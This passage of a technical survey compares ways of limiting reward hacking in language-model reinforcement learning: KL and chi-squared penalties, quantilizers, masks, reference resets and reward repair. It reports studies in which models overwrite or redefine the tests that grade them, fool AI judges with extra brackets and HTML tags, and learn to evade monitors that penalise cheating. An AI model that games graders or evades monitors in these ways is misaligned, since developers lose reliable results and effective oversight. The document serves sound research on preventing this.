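The symbol $\propto$ leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The second round applies the same formula with $\pi_1$ as the reference:

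$$\pi_2(y) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each further round multiplies by the same factor, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/k)}.$$

As the number of rounds grows, the effective coefficient $\beta/k$ goes to zero, and the policy approaches a pure maximiser of the proxy.

The table follows the four-answer example through eight rounds with $\beta = 4$, a setting that is safe for one round.

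| Round | How often it gives the hack | KL from the previous round's model (nats) | KL from the first model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 4.5% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 23% | 0.07 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 65% | 0.10 | 3.96 |

No round moves the policy more than 0.10 nats from its reference, and the divergences from all eight rounds add up to only 0.35 nats. Yet the final policy is 3.96 nats from the first model, because the KL divergence across several steps can be larger than the sum of the divergences at each step. A developer who records only the divergence within each round would miss most of the change. The developer could detect it by keeping a copy of the first model and measuring the divergence from that as well, which requires running one more model on a sample of replies.

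Quantilizers behave the same way. Taking the top 10% of the reference model's outputs, and then the top 10% of those, is the same as taking the top 1% at once. Two rounds with $q = 0.1$ therefore allow a hundredfold increase in harm, compared with tenfold for one round.

Developers often move the reference deliberately. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference as a way to set the strength of regularisation. A fixed reference keeps the policy near the first model, while updating the reference every round lets the policy move away, so that training in effect pursues the reward without a penalty. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, recommend refreshing the reference when the first model rarely produces correct answers, since each round makes those answers easier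 to sample in the next. Refreshing also makes rare hacks easier to sample if they pass the correctness check.

Training in several stages usually involves different rewards. The derivation still works, with one factor for each stage:

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(y)}{\beta_1} + \dots + \frac{r_k(y)}{\beta_k}\right).$$

A mistake's effect accumulates across stages if their rewards share it, but if the mistakes are unrelated, a hack that one stage favours may not be reinforced by the others. Correcting the reward later isn't enough to undo the damage. If the corrected reward gives the hack and the ordinary answer the same score, the last stage leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. To make the hack a thousand times rarer relative to the ordinary answer at $\beta = 1$, the new reward has to score the hack 6.9 points lower.

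These results describe ideal training. In practice, resetting the reference can have other effects, some of them helpful. The first model also isn't always the most trustworthy. A model trained only to predict internet text may produce abuse or dangerous instructions that a later stage has made rare, and a penalty that compares the policy with the first model would bring back some of that behaviour. A newer reference is safer if developers have checked that the training between the two models removed bad behaviour and didn't add any. Resetting the reference on a fixed schedule, or whenever the reward stops rising, doesn't assure them of this.

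## What good behaviour is ruled out

A limit that keeps a policy away from rare harmful outputs also keeps it away from rare good ones. Suppose the reference model gives some excellent output with probability $p$. A quantilizer can give it with probability at most $p/q$, and best-of-n with probability at most $np$. A mask whose floor is above $p$ rules it out entirely. Under a KL penalty, the policy may give it every time, but is then penalised for a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ nats from the reference model.

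The KL and chi-squared penalties therefore allow a rare output if its proxy reward is high enough. The table shows how much higher its reward must be than that of the alternatives for the optimal policy to produce it half the time, assuming the alternatives all have the same reward.

| Reference probability | Most that a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ can give it | Advantage needed under a KL penalty | Advantage needed under a chi-squared penalty |
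|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 4.6$\beta$ | 99$\beta$ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.2$\beta$ | 10,000$\beta$ |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 13.8$\beta$ | 1,000,000$\beta$ |

Designers would choose a smaller $\beta$ for the chi-squared penalty than for KL, but the advantage needed still grows in proportion to $1/p$, compared with $\log(1/p)$ under KL. This faster growth makes the chi-squared penalty better than KL at stopping rare hacks, but it stops rare discoveries just as effectively.

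In the four-answer example, any setting that keeps the hack below 1% of answers produces the novel answer at most about once in 100,000 answers. The reference model produces the hack 999 times as often as the novel answer. The hack also has the higher proxy reward, so every method multiplies its probability by at least as much as the novel answer's. A mask that removes the hack also removes the novel answer.

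None of these limits depends on true reward. If the answer labelled "hack" had a true reward of 5 instead of −10, every method would produce the same policy, and the designers would suppress their best answer.

### Move 37

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. After the match, Google estimated from its data that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

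If the reference had been a model of human play, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could have played the move with probability at most 1 in 1,000, and one with $q = 0.01$ with probability at most 1 in 100. A mask with a floor of 0.001 would have forbidden it. Playing it with certainty would have added 9.2 nats to the KL divergence from the reference, so a limit of 10 nats for the whole game would have allowed one such move but not two.

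Lee's 78th move helped him win the fourth game, and Google estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000 too. A model that imitates many experts gives a low probability to a move that one of them finds on an exceptional day. A limit based on typical human play therefore rules out some of the best human play as well.

AlphaGo's developers didn't need such a limit. The program learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. It was rewarded for winning, which was what the developers wanted, so a strange move that won could not be a hack.

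Most designers can't easily measure the true reward, and keeping a policy close to the reference can rule out much of the possible improvement. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulator, training with the best limit on distance from the reference policy achieved only about a fifth of the improvement from training on the true reward. Cohen and Hutter expected their pessimistic agent to do only modestly better than its human mentor.

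### New answers made of likely steps

The main reply to this objection is that a new answer may consist entirely of familiar steps. A limit on individual tokens would allow such an answer even when it is extremely improbable as a whole.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can produce new abilities by making a model more reliable at steps it can already do. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$). If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 16.8% of the time.

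Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations from four invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that combined two to five operations. Success on these problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some skills, which the researchers attribute to an objective that rewards the average over all tasks.

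How much a limit interferes here depends on where it applies. Each of the five steps becomes only 2.3 times as likely, but the whole solution becomes 69 times as likely. The KL divergence for the five steps is about 1.7 nats. A quantilizer that samples complete solutions with $q = 0.1$ could raise the success rate to 2.4% at most. A token mask need not interfere at all, but for the same reason it lets through hacks made of ordinary tokens.

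Pang and colleagues measured how far down the list of likely tokens a model has to go to write a correct answer. They examined correct solutions that two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, wrote to school mathematics and programming problems. Every token was among the model's eight most likely at that point. In the solutions supplied with the problems, 99.2% of the mathematics tokens and 97.7% of the programming tokens were among the smaller model's 32 most likely.

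They conclude that restricting a model to such tokens doesn't cap its performance, but the evidence doesn't establish this. A model's own samples consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, and the test covers only problems it already solved. Even small gaps in coverage can also exclude most full solutions. If the missing 0.8% of tokens were spread evenly, only about a fifth of 200-token mathematics solutions would pass a top-32 mask unchanged. If the mask allowed only the top four tokens, which cover 95.3%, about one in 15,000 would pass.

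A blocked solution may have an equally good paraphrase, and Pang and colleagues found that the missing tokens were mainly rare symbols or came at the very start of an answer. These results are good evidence that token masks do little damage on tasks a model can already do, but much weaker evidence about problems whose solution depends on an idea to which the model assigns a low probability.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

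A limit rules out no good behaviour in practice if training without it would not have found the rare good answers either. Many researchers have asked whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

Researchers usually measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the base model catches up with the trained model at large $k$, the base model could already produce the right answers, but only rarely.

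Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

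During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained models' answers. Yue and colleagues had removed the KL penalty from their runs comparing algorithms, so a penalty can't explain the narrowing there. When they added a weak penalty (coefficient 0.001), single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower.

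Wu and colleagues then examined ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. They gave the trained and base models up to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the task. One ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier ProRL version succeeded on 96% with one attempt, against 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. ProRL did stay ahead of the base model on three kinds of puzzle at every number of attempts tested.

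Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found a similar pattern in 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The starting models had already learned to reason at length. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the allowed number of tokens or from getting familiar problems right more often. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang then resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of the successes held up.

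Other studies found clear gains in what a model can solve. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built puzzles in a new programming language, based on a Flash game about robot factories. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only programs that passed every test also failed, because no program passed.

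Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test passed. This reward soon stopped rising, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They then switched to the strict reward. The model passed less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then suddenly learned a strategy that solved the whole family. In related tests on simulations of bouncing balls, trained models handled harder or recombined versions of familiar problems well, but struggled when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

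In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters using fixed rules, which let them check every step of its reasoning. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter. The hardest strings took too many steps to fit within the 256-token limit. Before the reward training, the model never solved the two hardest groups of problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it solved them reliably within 16 attempts.

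The trained model had learned to merge steps. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", it would turn "bae" straight into "a". The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so invalid shortcuts could also have earned it. Such shortcuts stayed rare, probably because the model didn't know the target letter and an invalid step would seldom lead to it. The merged steps complicate the reply about likely steps, because they did not occur as single steps in pretraining, so a strict mask from the pretrained model might have blocked them.

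Two further studies found gains on practical programming tasks. *AuXSpec* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that the original model did not, and the original solved one that the trained model did not. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that training a model to write competition programs increased the number of problems it could solve, while training it to judge programs improved its success rate only when it had few attempts.

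| Study | Task | Attempts per problem | Solved before (%) | Solved after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 8,192 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Sun and colleagues | Robot-factory programs | 128 | 0 | 100 |
| *AuXSpec* | Program specifications | 256 | 85.7 | 96.3 |
| *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* | Competition programming | 256 | 57–59 | 73 |

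### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how many attempts each study gives the model. A model that fails 128 times in a row on one problem could still solve it 2% of the time, while 16,384 straight failures would put its success rate below about 1 in 5,000. *KARL* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning taught a search agent new abilities, because the agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. By Wu and colleagues' standard, sixteen attempts would be far too few to show this.

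How much a model gains from reinforcement learning also depends on the base model. Base models have seen a lot of competition mathematics, so they can already solve most standard problems and have little left to gain. Sun and colleagues designed their programming language so that no model could have seen it. A base model may also need some experience of combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples with two linked problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five. Without those examples, it made no progress, although it could solve each problem separately. *Select and Improve* notes that an earlier study found the opposite.

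The reward and the training algorithm can also change the outcome. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO with a new method on a 4-billion-parameter model. The model trained with the new method solved three competition problems that neither the base model nor the GRPO model solved. Unlike the solutions Yue and colleagues examined, these solutions were much less probable under the base model than its own wrong answers.

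Whether a limit on probability ratios rules out an ability depends more on how rare the ability was than on whether it is "new". If all the graph-colouring puzzles were equally hard, going from 12% to 96% would make correct answers eight times as likely, which a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ allows. The robot-factory result needed a far larger change. There were no correct programs in 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, so the average success rate was below about 0.023%, with 95% confidence. Reaching 100% therefore takes a KL divergence of at least 8.4 nats, and no quantilizer with $q$ above about 1/4,300 could reach it.

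Moderate limits on divergence from the reference model allow much of what reinforcement learning currently achieves on familiar mathematics, but they would block some of its most striking successes on unfamiliar tasks.

### Finding an answer the reference model hardly ever gives

A penalty that permits a rare answer still doesn't help training find it. Sun and colleagues sampled 768 programs per training step, so an answer that the model gives once in a million attempts would appear about once every 1,300 steps.

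Theorists describe this problem in terms of *coverage*, which is how much probability a model gives to good answers. To find a good answer of probability $p$ with a failure rate of at most $\delta$, best-of-n needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

samples. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and a failure rate of 5%, this is about 30,000. When $p$ varies between prompts, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives a number of samples that grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, because a few hard prompts can account for most of the failures. It also warns that good coverage at the start may not last, since the policy generates its own training samples and its coverage changes as it learns.

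*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) finds that the same quantity, the base model's probability of giving the correct reply, determines how much training a model needs. The paper analyses a simplified language model with exactly one correct reply to each prompt. If the base model gives that reply with probability $\alpha$, a version of the standard training method needs a number of reward checks roughly proportional to $1/\alpha$. If the base model does no better than random guessing, this number can grow exponentially with the length of the reply. In the worst case, no training algorithm that gets feedback only on the final result can avoid this exponential growth.

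Feedback on each step removes the exponential growth. Guessing a ten-digit code can take ten billion attempts if the lock shows only whether the whole code is right, but at most 100 if it confirms each digit. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu similarly prove that, in their models, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the length when a reward model evaluates each token.

In experiments, too, rewarding complete successes isn't enough when successes almost never happen. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tried to train models to produce a particular quotation. Models that initially gave the quotation almost no probability completely failed to learn it.

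*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) studies deliberate exploration as a remedy, using a model's internal representations to choose which replies to check. If 990 of 1,000 replies make the same mistake in different words, a method that grouped them together could check one of them and the other ten replies, instead of all 1,000. This reduces the number of checks but can't find a good reply that the model never writes.

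Partial credit and deliberate exploration both bring back the risk of reward hacking that the limits were meant to reduce. Partial credit is a proxy for success, and in the robot-factory experiment partial-credit scores rose while almost no program worked. Deliberate exploration favours unusual replies, and a learned reward model is least reliable on those. Exploration is much safer with a verifier that recognises success correctly, because an unusual reply then earns a reward only if it is good.

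### Widening the limit safely

Designers can make good outputs more common in the reference model before they apply any limit. In the four-answer example, suppose they retrain the reference model on checked data until it gives the novel answer 1% of the time, and the ordinary answer less often by the same amount. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would then give the novel answer 10% of the time, and the mean true reward would rise from 1.88 to 2.08. A mask with a floor of 0.005 would remove the hack, and the policy would give the novel answer every time, for a true reward of 4.

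Fine-tuning on worked solutions seems better suited to this than further reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model both ways on the same mathematics dataset. With 256 attempts per problem, fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of problems solved on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On one of them, reinforcement learning scored higher with a single attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%).

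Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on the reasoning of a stronger one solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Designers who train a model this way have to trust the stronger model too, because its solutions may contain hacks. The method requires someone to have already found the good answer, which would have ruled out AlphaGo's move 37. The results in *Select and Improve* suggest a partial way around this, since people could check simple examples of a new skill and let reinforcement learning extend it to harder cases.

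Designers choosing a reference model shouldn't rely only on how well it predicts text on average. In *The Coverage Principle* (2025), models training on a graph-reasoning task kept improving in their average fit to the data, but their coverage of good answers sometimes got worse. Sampling many replies and counting the good ones measures coverage more directly.

People can also approve particular departures from the reference behaviour. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the proxy reward without confining it to the reference policy. They then show people pairs of runs, one from each policy, and ask which is better. If people prefer the reference run but the proxy scores the other run higher, the method mainly lowers the reward for what happened in the rejected run. It then trains a new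 policy and repeats the process.

In the four-answer example, one such comparison would expose the hack. Once the hack's score was corrected, a policy trained without any limit would always give the novel answer. On several tasks known for reward hacking, including the motorway merge, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives it was tested against, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The reference policy didn't have to be good, since it served only as a contrast.

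However, the experiments used the true reward to simulate human judgements, so they don't show how well the method works when people make systematic mistakes. Experts asked about move 37 during the game would probably have rejected it. Approval works better once people can see the outcome, but then the policy has to act first, which is safe in a simulator but may not be elsewhere.

Designers can loosen the limit where a program can check answers, but only as far as the check is reliable. A computer-checked proof is very hard to fake, whereas a correct final number may be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on a set of competition problems. The trained model had answered six of these rarely solved problems correctly, but for two of them they found no correct reasoning in any of its samples.

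A developer could therefore use a weak penalty for proofs, a stronger one for programs with incomplete tests, and the strongest for replies that only a learned reward model scores. One network usually handles all these tasks, so behaviour it learns under the weak penalty may spread to the other tasks. Developers can check for this by measuring the policy's divergence from the reference model separately on each kind of task, including tasks they left out of training.

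## How the methods compare in language-model training

Whether a KL penalty helps a language model depends partly on how easily the model can exploit its reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with two rewards. One came from a program that checked the final answer and the required format. The other came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that scored each reply from 1 to 5, with access to the true answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved.

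| Reward | Model size | Before training | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the program, the penalty brought no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. With the judge, the penalty prevented the larger model's performance from collapsing. Without it, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and new HTML tags, and the larger model ended up far worse than it began.

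Gradient regularisation did best in all four cases, and it doesn't use a reference model at all. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2,$$

where $\nabla J$ is the gradient, which measures how fast the expected proxy reward changes as the network's weights change. The idea is that hacks sit on sharp peaks. If a judge overrates a wrong answer because of one odd arrangement of brackets, a small change to the brackets will lower the score, whereas a correct explanation should survive slight rewording. If true reward varies smoothly, two nearly identical replies with very different proxy scores mean that the proxy is wrong about at least one of them.

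The proof behind this assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which doesn't describe how language models generate text. The paper also acknowledges that a proxy could have a broad, flat region of wrong answers, although none appeared in its experiments. Code that overwrites its own tests might be an example, since it passes regardless of how the model writes the rest of the program.

The same paper tested resetting the reference model at regular intervals. Four models learned to summarise online posts, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model acted as the gold standard. With resets, the share of summaries that beat the dataset's own rose for three models (from 62.2% to 78.1%, 68.5% to 76.4% and 54.1% to 70.2%) and fell slightly for the fourth (from 82.5% to 82.0%). For the one model tested with different fixed values of $\beta$, none matched the gold reward achieved with resets, although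 resets should in theory be equivalent to a weaker penalty.

The difference seems to come from the path training takes. After each reset, the gradient spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the proxy's errors on the current policy's summaries, so the next round started where the proxy was more accurate. Resets didn't have the same advantage on a set of general instructions, where they did slightly better than a fixed reference at one model size and worse at two. Gradient regularisation did best at all three sizes.

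### When the penalty preserves a hack

A KL penalty can also keep a policy at a worse mixture of answers than it would reach without the penalty. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer.

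In theory, training with a KL penalty and a pass-or-fail reward preserves the reference model's ratio of hacks to correct answers. In practice, the ratio changes because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Suppose the wrong answer "37" passes on only one of 64 problems. Training on the other 63 lowers the probability of "37", and some of that reduction carries over to the one where it passes.

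Before training, hacks made up about 13% of accepted answers. When each wrong answer could pass the verifier on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced this share to 2.5%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 eliminated this reduction and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Hacks explain only part of the lost accuracy, because the penalty also held back ordinary learning. Even with hacks at 13% of accepted answers, accuracy could have reached about 0.87. The remaining loss of about 0.05 came from answers that the verifier rejected.

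The risk of reward hacking was greatest when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, because then none of them trained the model away from it. At one learning rate, the hacks' share of accepted answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. A penalty that kept the share at its original 13% would be much better there. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

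This may matter for coding tasks, where rewriting the test file works on every task but a wrong program that passes one weak set of tests works only on that task. Li and colleagues suggest this difference could explain why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacking, but they haven't tested this on full-sized models.

### Distance without direction

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but not which way. Suppose training starts at the reference model, follows the exact gradient, and uses a pass-or-fail reward. The penalised objective never falls, and the pass rate can't exceed 1. If $p_0$ is the initial pass rate, the divergence is therefore at most $(1-p_0)/\beta$. A standard inequality, Pinsker's, turns this into a limit on the probability $h$ of a hack:

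$$|h - h_{\text{ref}}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}}{2}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{2\beta}}.$$

The limit is very loose at ordinary settings. With $p_0 = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.04$, the right-hand side is 2.7, which is no constraint because a probability cannot change by more than 1. For the limit to guarantee that the probability of hacking changes by at most ten percentage points, $\beta$ would have to be 30, and the ideal policy would then raise the odds of passing by only about 3%.

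No method that relies only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B, and compare a case where A is correct and B is a hack with a case where the reverse is true. The verifier, reference model and penalty are the same in both cases, so training produces the same policy. If that policy gives B less often, it reduces hacking in the first case and correct answers in the second. The same limit applies to gradient regularisation, and the probability of hacks rose under it in one of the paper's small simulations.

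However, designers often know something that rules out one of the worlds. If they have checked that the reference model rarely hacks, and that it gives A often and B almost never, they can tell that B is likely to be the hack. The safeguards in this family depend on that knowledge, and the proof shows that designers have to get it from somewhere other than the verifier.

Moya and colleagues use audits to check whether answers accepted by the verifier are correct. Their correction makes the hacks found by the audits less likely, after removing any part of the update that would change the overall pass rate. They tested it on a model with 0.5 billion parameters that had to replace digits according to rules, while the verifier checked only the last two. The model passed the verifier 99.4% of the time after ordinary training, but was correct only 2.2% of the time. Auditing every accepted answer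 raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The test didn't include a KL penalty.

### Coding tasks with graders the model can overwrite

Several recent experiments let a model tamper with the code that grades it. They show that reward hacking can continue despite a KL penalty, but they provide little evidence of how much a stronger penalty would help.

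In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. The model learned to cheat even though all their runs used a KL penalty. An earlier study of the same loophole, *Steering RL Training*, found that the model began to cheat within about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run, and cheated 79% of the time when evaluated.

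Wong and colleagues then subtracted reward whenever a monitor flagged cheating. Most runs still ended in hacking, whether the monitor was an AI judge or a probe of the model's internal activity, because the model learned to evade it. Simulated monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time worked as well or better, because their mistakes were random and a policy can't learn to exploit random mistakes.

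They also found less hacking when the training problems were easier, with or without a monitor. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a KL penalty protects against cheating mainly on problems the reference model can solve honestly. However, easier problems also make honest work more rewarding under any method.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can amplify a small fault in the reference model. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by editing the tests or the problem. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated, but the usual filter had kept them because they passed the tests. After reinforcement learning, two of the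 fine-tuned models cheated more than 96% of the time, while Llama3.1-8B, which is the same size, hardly cheated.

If a fine-tuned model cheated at the same 1.2% rate as its training data, raising that rate to 96% would take a KL divergence of only about 4.1 nats, which a limit of 10 nats would allow. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would cap cheating at 12%, which is much lower than 96% but still ten times the original rate.

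Other coding studies compare different kinds of safeguards. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a model write access to its tests and mainly compares methods that detect or suppress the shortcut of altering them, including an AI judge. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* changes the prompts. The model writes practice answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then is trained on those answers as if the instructions had permitted it, so it learns to behave well even when misbehaviour is allowed.

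Recontextualization prevented models from overwriting evaluation functions, writing special cases to pass incorrect tests, and putting a metric ahead of the quality of a chat reply. Its developers think it lets training reward rise more than a penalty strong enough to stop this behaviour would, but the evidence is mixed. Unlike a KL penalty, it needs someone to anticipate the misbehaviour well enough to write instructions about it.

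### Measuring distance somewhere else

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises the KL divergence between the trained model's and the reference model's predictions of each token in the user's prompt, but doesn't restrict the replies. Across three tasks, fewer than 3% of replies were hacks, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and true accuracy was as good or better. The paper's explanation is that models learn to hack by changing how they represent the task.

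The guarantees about probability ratios don't apply to this method, because a policy could predict prompts exactly as before and still answer them very differently. The method's success is a reason to doubt that the distance between replies is always the best thing to limit.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also argue that token-level penalties restrict a policy too much. They train a reward model to compress each reply into features relevant to human preferences, then penalise replies whose features are far from those of the initial model's replies. A polite rewording, for example, might change many token probabilities but few of these features. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a difference as larger if the initial model's replies vary little in that direction.

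Across four language models and 15 datasets, replies that GPT-4 identified as hacks were clear outliers by this measure. The method still depends on the reward model keeping the features that distinguish a hack from an honest answer.

### Repairing the reward

A distance limit is useless when the reference policy is poor, because staying close to it means behaving badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, reward repair, doesn't need a good reference policy. It corrects the proxy reward by comparing runs of the trained and reference policies. When the proxy already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the method tries to leave both scores unchanged.

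In the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato simulators, reward repair outperformed training on the original proxy with the best of the divergence penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed. It still matched or beat every alternative when the reference was a randomly initialised policy. But in the insulin task, very long training on the repaired reward eventually lowered performance, so it was still necessary to know when to stop training.

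Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free judgements on every pair of runs, which would be hard to get for a language model.

### Quantilizers and masks

No one appears to have published a test of a quantilizer on a language model. The closest experiments use best-of-n and its softened variants. One variant, Best-of-Poisson from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, closely approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty, so its results are better evidence about that penalty than about quantilizers. Researchers have tested BSPO's softer penalty on unfamiliar tokens and masks based on the current policy, but apparently not a strict mask from a frozen, trusted model as a defence against reward hacking.

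Testing quantilizers on pass-or-fail tasks might add little. All passing replies have the same score, so in the ideal case a quantilizer, best-of-n with random tie-breaking, a KL penalty and a chi-squared penalty would all keep the reference model's proportion of honest to dishonest passes. They would differ only in how often they fail. A mask could change that proportion by removing hacks below its floor, so it would be more useful to test a frozen mask, which has not yet been tested.

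### Why the comparisons can mislead

Researchers usually tune each method and report its best setting, which they often choose using a measure of true reward that designers don't have in practice. The reported results therefore don't show how much damage a wrong setting does. The table compares a good setting for each method with one ten times looser in the four-answer example.

| Method | Good setting | True reward | Ten times looser | True reward |
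|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Floor of 0.005 | 2.00 | Floor of 0.0005 | −10.00 |
| Quantilizer | $q = 0.1$ | 1.88 | $q = 0.01$ | 0.80 |
| Best-of-n | $n = 20$ | 1.64 | $n = 200$ | −0.17 |
| Chi-squared penalty | $\beta = 0.05$ | 1.52 | $\beta = 0.005$ | −1.68 |
| KL penalty | $\beta = 4$ | 1.09 | $\beta = 0.4$ | −8.99 |

The mask goes from best to worst when its setting is off by a factor of ten, although a floor of 0.05 would have withstood the same error. A tenfold change doesn't mean the same thing for each method, so this isn't a fair ranking either. Results across a wide range of settings are more useful than a single best score.

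Many experiments also use a larger reward model or an AI judge as a stand-in for true quality. In the general-instruction test of gradient regularisation, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and then judged the results. If its judgements favour confident padding, the reward model will learn to reward padding, the policy will produce it, and the judge will score it as an improvement. Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this shared bias, but they cover only a narrow kind of hack.

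Methods can produce policies with the same KL divergence from the reference model and still differ in safety. In the four-answer example, a policy that gives the hack 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.37 nats and a true reward of −0.01. A policy that gives the good answer 43% of the time, and otherwise answers as the reference model does, has the same divergence but a true reward of 1.42.

Some tests may also underrate the KL penalty because they use GRPO's weaker, reversed version of it.

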